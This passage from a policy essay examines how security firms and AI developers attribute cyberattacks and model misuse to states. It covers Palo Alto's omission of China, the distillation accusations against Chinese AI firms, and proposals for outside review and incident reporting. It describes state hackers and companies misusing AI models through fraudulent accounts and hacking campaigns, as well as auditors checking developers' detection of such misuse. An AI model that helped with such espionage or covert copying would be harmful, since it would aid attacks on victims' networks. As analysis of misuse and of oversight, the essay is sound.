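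The two anonymous sources did not identify the executives or quote the draft, so it is unclear how firmly the researchers had blamed China. Palo Alto's first answer included the sentence "Attribution is irrelevant." Nicole Hockin, its vice president of global communications, then called the idea that China's procurement rules had influenced the report "speculative and false". She said the firm had chosen its words to best inform and protect governments. In the remarks Reuters quoted, she did not deny that an earlier draft had named Beijing.

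Palo Alto left plenty of clues pointing to China in the published version. The hackers kept to China's time zone, GMT+8, though this is as weak a clue as it was for GTG-1002. But they also focused on Czech government networks after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama in August 2025, and they targeted Thailand on 5 November, the week before a Thai king's first state visit to Beijing. Few governments besides China's would care about both events. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the rival firm SentinelOne, told Reuters that the activity was part of a wider pattern of campaigns linked to China.

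Specialists could therefore still work out the likely sponsor, and Palo Alto could tell victims privately. The greater harm was that the omission made the firm's reports harder to interpret. Palo Alto had blamed China for other hacks as recently as September 2025. When a firm names states in some reports and not in others, readers will assume it lacked evidence in the reports that name no one. If the real reason was fear of retaliation, that assumption is wrong. GovCERT.ch also declined to name a state in the RUAG case, but it published its reasons. Palo Alto could have written that it was withholding its view of the sponsor, though China might have taken that as an accusation too.

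Omissions like this also distort the public record. Suppose security firms expose 100 campaigns in a year, 40 of them Chinese, and firms with staff in China find half of those 40. If these firms stop naming China, a researcher who counts named sponsors will find 20 Chinese campaigns and may conclude that Chinese hacking has halved. This is a practical problem for anyone studying whether pressure on China works, because the drop in Chinese theft around 2015 is known largely from security firms' observations.

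Palo Alto left out the country again in May 2026, when it called the hackers who had exploited a previously unknown flaw in its own firewalls "likely state-sponsored". SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking* points to China, mainly because Chinese groups have often used the same two tunnelling tools and destroyed logs. Both tools are open source, so the public evidence was weaker than in February and the decision not to name a country is easier to defend. But Palo Alto also had an interest in calling the group state-sponsored, because a security company whose product has failed looks better if the attacker was a government. It could do this without naming the government and risking reprisals.

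*If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*, published on the Australian policy site The Strategist, contrasts Palo Alto with Google, which in the same few days named China as the country running the most cyber campaigns. The article acknowledges that staff safety and market access are legitimate concerns, but argues that silence encourages Beijing and leaves the public badly informed. The point about the public is stronger, since hacking groups have mostly carried on after being exposed. The article also proposes rewarding firms that attribute openly, and barring companies with operations in China from some defence work under AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. That would replace one commercial pressure with another, because a firm that stood to win defence contracts by naming China would have a reason to name it on weak evidence.

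### What researchers have found about commercial reports

Commercial interests affect what security firms publish in ways other than fear of a government. Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay (2021), in *A Tale of Two Cybers*, examined 629 reports that security firms had published over about a decade. Only 82 of them, or 13%, discussed a threat to activists, independent journalists or other parts of civil society. Maschmeyer and his colleagues argue that firms concentrate on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims because paying customers worry about those threats, and that the reports serve as advertising as well as intelligence.

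The 13% figure can't prove bias by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. Deibert also directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which specialises in studying such attacks, so he would notice when others leave them out. The three researchers supported the count with case studies of how firms had covered operations against civil society. Their explanation is plausible even if the firms are honest, because firms learn about break-ins on their customers' networks, and few activists can afford to be customers.

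AI developers should be less prone to this bias because they see the attacker's account, whoever the victim is. Their reports contain many such cases, including the tools for spying on Iranians and the briefings on Chinese dissidents that Anthropic described in September 2026.

In *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* (2021), Sasha Romanosky and Benjamin Boudreaux examined how private accusations affect the American government. Companies can see networks that the government can't, and they can publish findings that officials would have to keep secret. But a company may also alert hackers whom an agency is still watching, or pressure the government to respond before it is ready. A company that publishes for its own reasons doesn't suffer these harms, so it has little incentive to consider them unless it asks the government first.

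### What an AI developer gains and risks

Publicity is the most obvious benefit of disclosure. Critics called Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report marketing, and it did advertise how much work Claude could do, but it also disclosed to customers that hackers had misused the product for weeks. Exposing hackers shows that a security firm's product works, but an AI developer that does so reveals that its safeguards failed before its investigators succeeded.

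Another charge is that companies disclose misuse to influence regulation. After the November report, US senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Regulatory capture means companies shaping rules to suit themselves, usually at competitors' expense. LeCun thought companies were using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Meta published open-weight models, so he had an interest in the outcome too.

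His charge doesn't fit the November report well, because the hackers used a closed model on Anthropic's own servers. It fits better with Anthropic's later accusations that Chinese companies had copied Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic warned that risks multiply when a copied model is released openly. It also argued that the copying strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

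Accusing China doesn't reliably win a company favour in Washington. Nine days after the February post, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) described how the U.S. government could use Chinese models while shutting out a leading American one. An expert at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that this treatment could discourage innovation and help Chinese labs.

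Threat reports can also create legal risks for a developer in its own country. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents from companies it investigates, and its investigators can use a published list of incidents to decide which internal records to request. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer fewer, shorter reports.

Threat reports may also make customers uneasy about how much a developer can read, because a convincingly detailed report quotes or paraphrases what people typed and uploaded. A foreign ministry choosing an AI supplier might be impressed by the investigation but still buy a model it can run on its own computers.

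### How exposure to the Chinese market differs

Thomas Rid, a disinformation scholar, told Reuters that naming a state has always carried risks, and that companies with local staff must also consider whether they are endangering their own people. Firms that accuse China differ greatly in how much they put staff at risk.

| Company | Business in China | Public treatment of China |
| --- | --- | --- |
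| Palo Alto Networks | Five offices; more than 70 people on LinkedIn say they work for it there | Named China in September 2025, but not in the February or May 2026 cases |
| Microsoft | Sells software and has a research laboratory in Beijing | Tied two groups that used OpenAI's models to China in 2024 |
| Google | Shelved a plan for a censored search engine in 2018 | Regularly names China |
| OpenAI | Does not offer its models there | Regularly says when operations likely came from China |
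| Anthropic | Does not sell Claude there, or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Accused the Chinese state in 2025 and Chinese AI companies in 2026 |

Palo Alto and the two AI companies fit the idea that having business in China makes firms cautious about accusing it, but Microsoft has more to lose there than Palo Alto and still named Chinese groups. Five companies are also too few to separate causes. For example, Anthropic says it stays out of China for national security reasons, so its view of the Chinese government may explain both its absence from the market and its willingness to accuse.

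OpenAI and Anthropic lose no direct sales by accusing China, because neither serves it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also keeps its models out of Hong Kong, and Anthropic does not serve Russia or Iran either. Accusations against these countries may be accurate, but they don't test whether a company would publish something that hurt its business. Naming United Arab Emirates officials, as Anthropic did in September 2026, was a better test because the country is an American partner and a market for American technology.

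### When the accuser is a competitor

Anthropic's accusations of copying are the hardest case, because Anthropic was both the alleged victim and a business rival of the companies it accused. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

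Anthropic again claimed "high confidence", and this time explained why. It relied on IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, and in some cases on corroboration from other companies that had seen the same activity. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic also used it to trace activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

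This is stronger public evidence than Anthropic gave for the Chinese state's role in the GTG-1002 attacks, partly because the claim is easier to prove. Linking accounts to a company's researchers is enough to implicate the company, and no one has to find out which official gave an order. But Anthropic published neither the metadata nor the names of the companies that corroborated its claim. If those were other American AI developers, they shared Anthropic's interest in making the accusation.

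The evidence supports some of Anthropic's claims better than others. Account records can show that people at Moonshot used false accounts, and the pattern of requests can suggest that they were collecting training data. Neither can show that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, as Anthropic wrote when it defended export controls. That would require knowing how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the data. Whether the copying was theft is also disputed. AI experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Fortune (2026) mentioned the accusation alongside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay to settle a copyright case of its own.

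The White House soon took up the accusation. In April it said that entities "principally based in China" were copying American models on an industrial scale, according to *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*. In June Anthropic wrote to senators and White House officials accusing Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude, with nearly 29 million exchanges, as The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune, noted that existing export controls did not cover large-scale distillation, and tied the dispute to doubts about whether Anthropic could defend its lead. Those doubts matter to Anthropic because it is considering a share listing. The accusation could help the listing by showing investors that Claude is worth copying, but it could also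 hurt by showing them that competitors can copy it.

In September the FBI, the NSA and CISA named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies judged that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026). If the government knew and did nothing, the copying was "state-ignored", step 3 of Healey's spectrum, which is a much weaker charge than sponsorship.

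### What the accused companies answered

None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed covered the February accusation, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. The most direct answer came in July, after Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly copying American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which performed close to the best American models. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in fifteen days.

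Xian's joke was a good answer to the claim about Fable, but not to the February accusation, which concerned older Claude models that Moonshot could have used for months. According to AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and found that it had been trained on data from an older Claude model, but not from Fable 5. If he was right, Moonshot did use Claude's outputs, and the American official weakened a sound accusation by adding the wrong model.

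China's Ministry of Commerce answered on the companies' behalf. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said that the American charges lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The two claims are in tension, although both could be true. The record also has a gap, because Anthropic can see people copying Claude but can't see an American company copying a Chinese model. DeepSeek or Alibaba might be able to, but neither appears to publish comparable threat reports.

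On 10 September Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, showed its customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's, and saved some of the exchanges for training. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to analyse one person's behaviour. An engineer's requests exposed working passwords and internal code from several Chinese companies.

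*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, states that Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry made outside office hours. Companies often avoid commenting on disputes that could end in sanctions, so this silence is not an admission. Jacob Klein of Anthropic openly described a commercial injury. He told Bloomberg that his company also uses distillation to improve its models, but objected to competitors doing it without authorisation to save time and undercut prices.

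Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to seek independent checks. Outsiders could run one of the models whose weights DeepSeek publishes and compare its answers with those from DeepSeek's online service. Moonshot and DeepSeek could also let an auditor examine their server logs. Until someone makes such checks, Anthropic's counts deserve more trust than its conclusions about export policy, because it has direct records of the traffic and Moonshot or DeepSeek could embarrass it by disproving the counts.

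Naming the companies was useful whatever Anthropic's motives were, because people who had uploaded passwords to Kimi or DeepSeek needed to know which service might have passed them on, and a warning about "an Asian AI company" would not have told them. Saying that the Chinese government knew about the copying would not have helped them protect anything.

### Misuse by a developer's own government

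OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic do not appear to have named the American or any other Western government as the sponsor of misuse in their threat reports. The nearest cases involve American partners. Google named Saudi Arabia, and Anthropic named the Emirati officials. OpenAI exposed the Israeli company STOIC, but reporters, not OpenAI, connected the campaign to an Israeli ministry.

That pattern could mean that Western governments do not misuse these models, but other explanations are possible. Developers look hardest where they expect trouble. Anthropic may demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to operate from countries it does not serve, such as China, Russia and Iran, but an American officer working from Virginia with an American credit card would not trigger that check. An experienced agency could also avoid developers' logs by using an open-weight model.

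Some of this conduct may not count as misuse when an ally does it. A government can negotiate a contract that permits uses forbidden to ordinary customers, and a developer would have no reason to put a permitted use in a threat report. The developer may not see the use if the agency runs the model on a classified network or if the developer has agreed not to keep the agency's data. If investigators did find something, secrecy rules or a court order could stop them from publishing it. In the United States, the FBI can demand customer records with a national security letter, which often forbids the recipient to reveal that it received one.

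Business pressure also favors accusing Beijing over Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic risk little by accusing Beijing, but if they accused Washington, they could lose contracts and invite regulation from the government that has most power over them. Palo Alto's executives reportedly hesitated to name China, which had already banned their software.

A developer's silence is stronger evidence that no misuse occurred if the developer would probably have detected and published it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an American agency has misused a company's model. If the company had only a 5% chance of detecting and publishing such misuse, its silence should lower that estimate to about 49%. If it had an 80% chance, its silence should lower the estimate to about 17%. Given the contracts, the secrecy rules and where developers look, the chance of detection and publication seems closer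 to 5%.

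## Proposals for outside review and required reporting

In every AI case so far, the company that found the misuse also judged the evidence, chose the wording and decided whether to publish. Some researchers and companies want outsiders to do part of that work. The most ambitious proposals predate AI developers' threat reports and would create an international body to investigate cyberattacks. Others would let outside researchers, competitors or government agencies check a developer's judgement. Some recent laws also require developers to report certain incidents.

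### An international attribution body

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, proposes a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 members, including technical experts from companies and universities and scholars of law and policy. Governments could not join, because they often keep their evidence secret and make accusations for political reasons, and would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own hacking. Its suggested members include Microsoft and CrowdStrike, but also Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei and ZTE.

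Only a victim could ask for an investigation, and the consortium would choose which requests to accept. Davis and colleagues cited the US Supreme Court, where four of the nine justices can accept a case, as a model for letting a minority select cases. A team, usually of fewer than ten people, would examine records from the victim's network under confidentiality agreements. Members would analyse the evidence separately before comparing conclusions. The consortium would give relevant parties time to respond, then publish its finding with a confidence level and any dissenting opinions. It could also say that solving a case would require government intelligence.

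Microsoft, which paid for the RAND study, set out its own version of the proposal in *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*. A non-governmental body of forensic experts would combine data from technology firms. It could consult government experts, but no government could veto its reports. It would investigate only the most serious attacks, such as those on power and water utilities, payment clearing or the internet's domain name servers.

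Neither design suits most misuse of AI models. Microsoft's threshold would exclude all the influence operations that OpenAI has exposed, and probably most of the spying. RAND's process starts with a victim who knows about the attack and opens its network to investigators, but in an AI case much of the best evidence is in the developer's logs. Propaganda usually involves no hacked network, and it is hard to say who the victim of "Stop News" was. RAND left some room for AI developers. The consortium would decide who counted as a victim, and Davis and colleagues asked whether this might include a company whose product the hackers had exploited. Others could also volunteer evidence.

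### Why nobody has built one

When Microsoft first proposed an independent attribution body in 2016, it acknowledged that governments might be "reluctant to empower an independent organization" with such sensitive findings, according to Lawfare's *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments*. The next year the G7 countries stressed each state's ability to decide for itself who had attacked it, but Microsoft's president thought this was not enough (Smith, 2017). In CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*, RAND's lead researcher said his team left governments out because the politics would have been too difficult.

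Leaving governments out makes the body easier to agree on but harder to fund. Davis and colleagues suggested funding it with money from charities at first, or from telecommunications and technology companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, often used as a model, has its own laboratory and a network of more than 20 certified ones. Its member states fund it under a treaty. In *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues doubted that a country would finance an organisation whose job was to expose its spies. They also asked why leading security firms would contribute skills they normally sell.

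Such a body also has to compete with the governments and private actors that already attribute attacks. Grindal and colleagues examined 82 suspected state operations from 2016 to early 2018 and found that private actors, including news organisations, had publicly attributed 48 of them without any government, while governments had attributed 15 on their own. Eichensehr, in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, argues that this decentralized system is faster because no one has to wait for the most hesitant participant, and that rival firms have an incentive to check each other's work. The Sony attack supports her point about speed. The FBI blamed North Korea within weeks, without having to wait for a coalition of security firms led by Novetta, which published its own analysis in February 2016, about 15 months after the attack, and did not name a state.

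The members would be open to pressure too. A Huawei engineer who signed a finding against China's security ministry would take a much greater risk than the one Palo Alto's executives reportedly avoided. Davis and colleagues thought a diverse membership and strict procedures would keep governments from altering findings. Publishing dissents would help readers notice a member who always defended one country, but not one who avoided awkward cases.

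The choice of cases could also reproduce an existing imbalance. In *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found that accusers had blamed China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for 75% of the state operations in their 2015–2020 data. If mostly Western victims asked for help, a neutral body could follow its rules and still accuse the same four countries.

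The closest thing to such a body may be the CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 with support from Microsoft. It helps victims and records attributions that others have made. The standard for attributing attacks remains unsettled. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) drafted treaty language on state responsibility for AI-driven attacks but left that standard for others to set.

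### Outside researchers, competitors and government agencies

A developer could get a second opinion without a new institution by showing its evidence to a few outside researchers in confidence. The researchers would then publish whether the evidence supported the company's wording, without revealing the evidence.

Social media companies have done something similar. In 2022 Twitter and Meta gave Graphika, a research company, and the Stanford Internet Observatory data on accounts they had removed. The researchers described several years of covert campaigns promoting American and allied interests abroad. Meta later said that people associated with the US military were behind the network it had removed. AI developers do not appear to have exposed any Western operation.

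Outside reviewers could catch mistaken accusations, but they would probably reject some correct ones too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer links 100 cases to a state with moderate confidence and is right about 70 of them. If reviewers reject half of the 30 wrong accusations and a tenth of the 70 right ones, the developer publishes 63 right and 15 wrong. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, but seven correct accusations go unpublished. The gain would be smaller if the developer chose which logs the reviewers saw, so reviewers would need to be able to ask for more.

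That creates a privacy problem. RAND's investigators would see the records of a victim who had invited them, whereas a developer's logs contain the words of users who never agreed to show them to a third party. Some of these users would be innocent, such as the owner of a stolen API key or the other customers of a reseller. Reviewers could read the logs at the developer's office with names removed, but the content of prompts often identifies people. The operators' reports to their superior may be the best evidence of a sponsor, but they are also the hardest to anonymise.

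Reviewers also need protection from legal and political pressure. The Stanford Internet Observatory faced lawsuits and a congressional investigation over its work on election misinformation, and by mid-2024 it had lost most of its staff. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure. A university with government grants might still hesitate to confirm a report that embarrassed its own government.

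Developers can also check with each other. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. Such sharing is quick, and a competitor who recognises the same operators may have evidence that the first developer lacks, such as a payment record or a careless remark. But the agreement does not oblige anyone to inform the public. The members at the time were all American companies, so they could not provide the range of viewpoints that RAND wanted, and they did not include the developers of the Chinese open-weight models that some hackers now use.

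A third option is to publish jointly with a government agency, or only after a delay that gives the agency time to act. Eichensehr lists six security firms, including Microsoft and FireEye, that reportedly alerted the US government before publishing. The government also reportedly gave Mandiant material for its APT1 report. She warns that such contacts make it unclear whether a private accusation is really private. A developer that worked with an agency would need to say so and identify which evidence was its own.

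An agency also has its own interests. It could publicise Chinese cases in the week of a vote on chip exports and hold back an Emirati one indefinitely. American groups objected to a similar arrangement in a letter to President Trump published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). They criticised a confidential process that gives the government priority access, and asked him to release the government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI systems.

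A fixed deadline would limit this power. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A developer could promise to publish its findings after a similar period unless the agency gave a specific reason for waiting, such as hackers still being inside a victim's network.

### What current rules require

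Laws now require some developers to report serious incidents, but none of the main rules makes a state's involvement a reason to report.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Who receives it | What the public learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophe to which a model contributed | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | A yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 |
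| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Yearly reports from that office |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, to which a model contributed | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Nothing automatically |
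| The US accord of September 2026 | Nothing to anyone outside the company and its auditors | A committee of the company's board | Nothing |

California's threshold is very high. A catastrophe must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and must involve a particular kind of model behaviour, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would not have qualified, because people approved the main steps and nobody reported harm on that scale.

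The EU code comes closest to covering state hacking. The code is voluntary, but it spells out a binding duty that the EU's AI Act places on developers of the most powerful models. A developer that learns its model contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach should tell the AI Office within five days, or within two if critical infrastructure has suffered serious and irreversible disruption. The report should describe the harm, the victim and the chain of events. The code does not list the attack's sponsor among the details to report, though a developer could include its suspicion. An influence operation would seldom count as a serious incident.

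President Trump signed the American accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor is to assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore find that a company keeps missing foreign hackers, but it is not asked to check whether the company blamed the right country.

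Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to settle control standards in January. Those standards could still require auditors to sample a company's attributions, including cases it chose not to publish.

### One case under each arrangement

Suppose a developer in California finds on a Monday that several users are asking its model for help with hacking a Portuguese water company, and that they are still inside the company's network. Reports they uploaded mention a "bureau" and its priorities, and their targets match those of one particular state. The developer has moderate confidence that they work for that state. The main alternative is that they are a criminal group hoping to sell the access.

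Under any of these arrangements, the developer can close the accounts and call the water company the same day. The company needs to know which passwords were stolen and which addresses the hackers used, and it can act on that information before anyone determines who sent them. The arrangements differ in who learns which state is suspected. Apart from the legal deadlines, the timings below are illustrative.

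| Arrangement | Who learns of the suspected state, and when | What the public learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer decides alone | Anyone it chooses to tell | An accusation after about two months, as with GTG-1002, or nothing |
| International body | Its investigators, after the water company asks for help and they accept the case | A finding with a confidence level, perhaps a year later |
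| Confidential review | Three researchers, in the second week | An accusation and the reviewers' opinion of it, after about two months |
| Sharing among developers | Competitors, within days | Nothing |
| Joint or delayed publication | Portugal's cybersecurity centre, on the first day | An accusation once the hackers are out, or when the deadline passes |
| SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Nobody, unless the attack becomes a catastrophe | Nothing about this case |
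| EU code | The AI Office, within five days, if the developer mentions its suspicion | Nothing |
| US accord | The board committee, at its next report | Nothing |

Suppose that on the tenth day a competitor recognises the same operators and finds them offering the water company's passwords for sale, which makes the criminal explanation much more likely. A developer that had named the state in the first week would have to retract, and the state would quote the retraction for years. If the developer had shared the details but not yet published, it could change its draft. The reviewers might have asked about criminals anyway, but they could not have answered the question without the competitor's evidence.

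If the competitor finds nothing and the reviewers agree with the developer, the Portuguese agency may still ask the developer not to publish the accusation, perhaps because Portugal is negotiating with the accused state. The developer can accept a first delay without harming the water company, because the company already has the warning. If the agency keeps asking, the reviewers could publish a yearly count of accusations that they approved but an agency held back, without naming the states.
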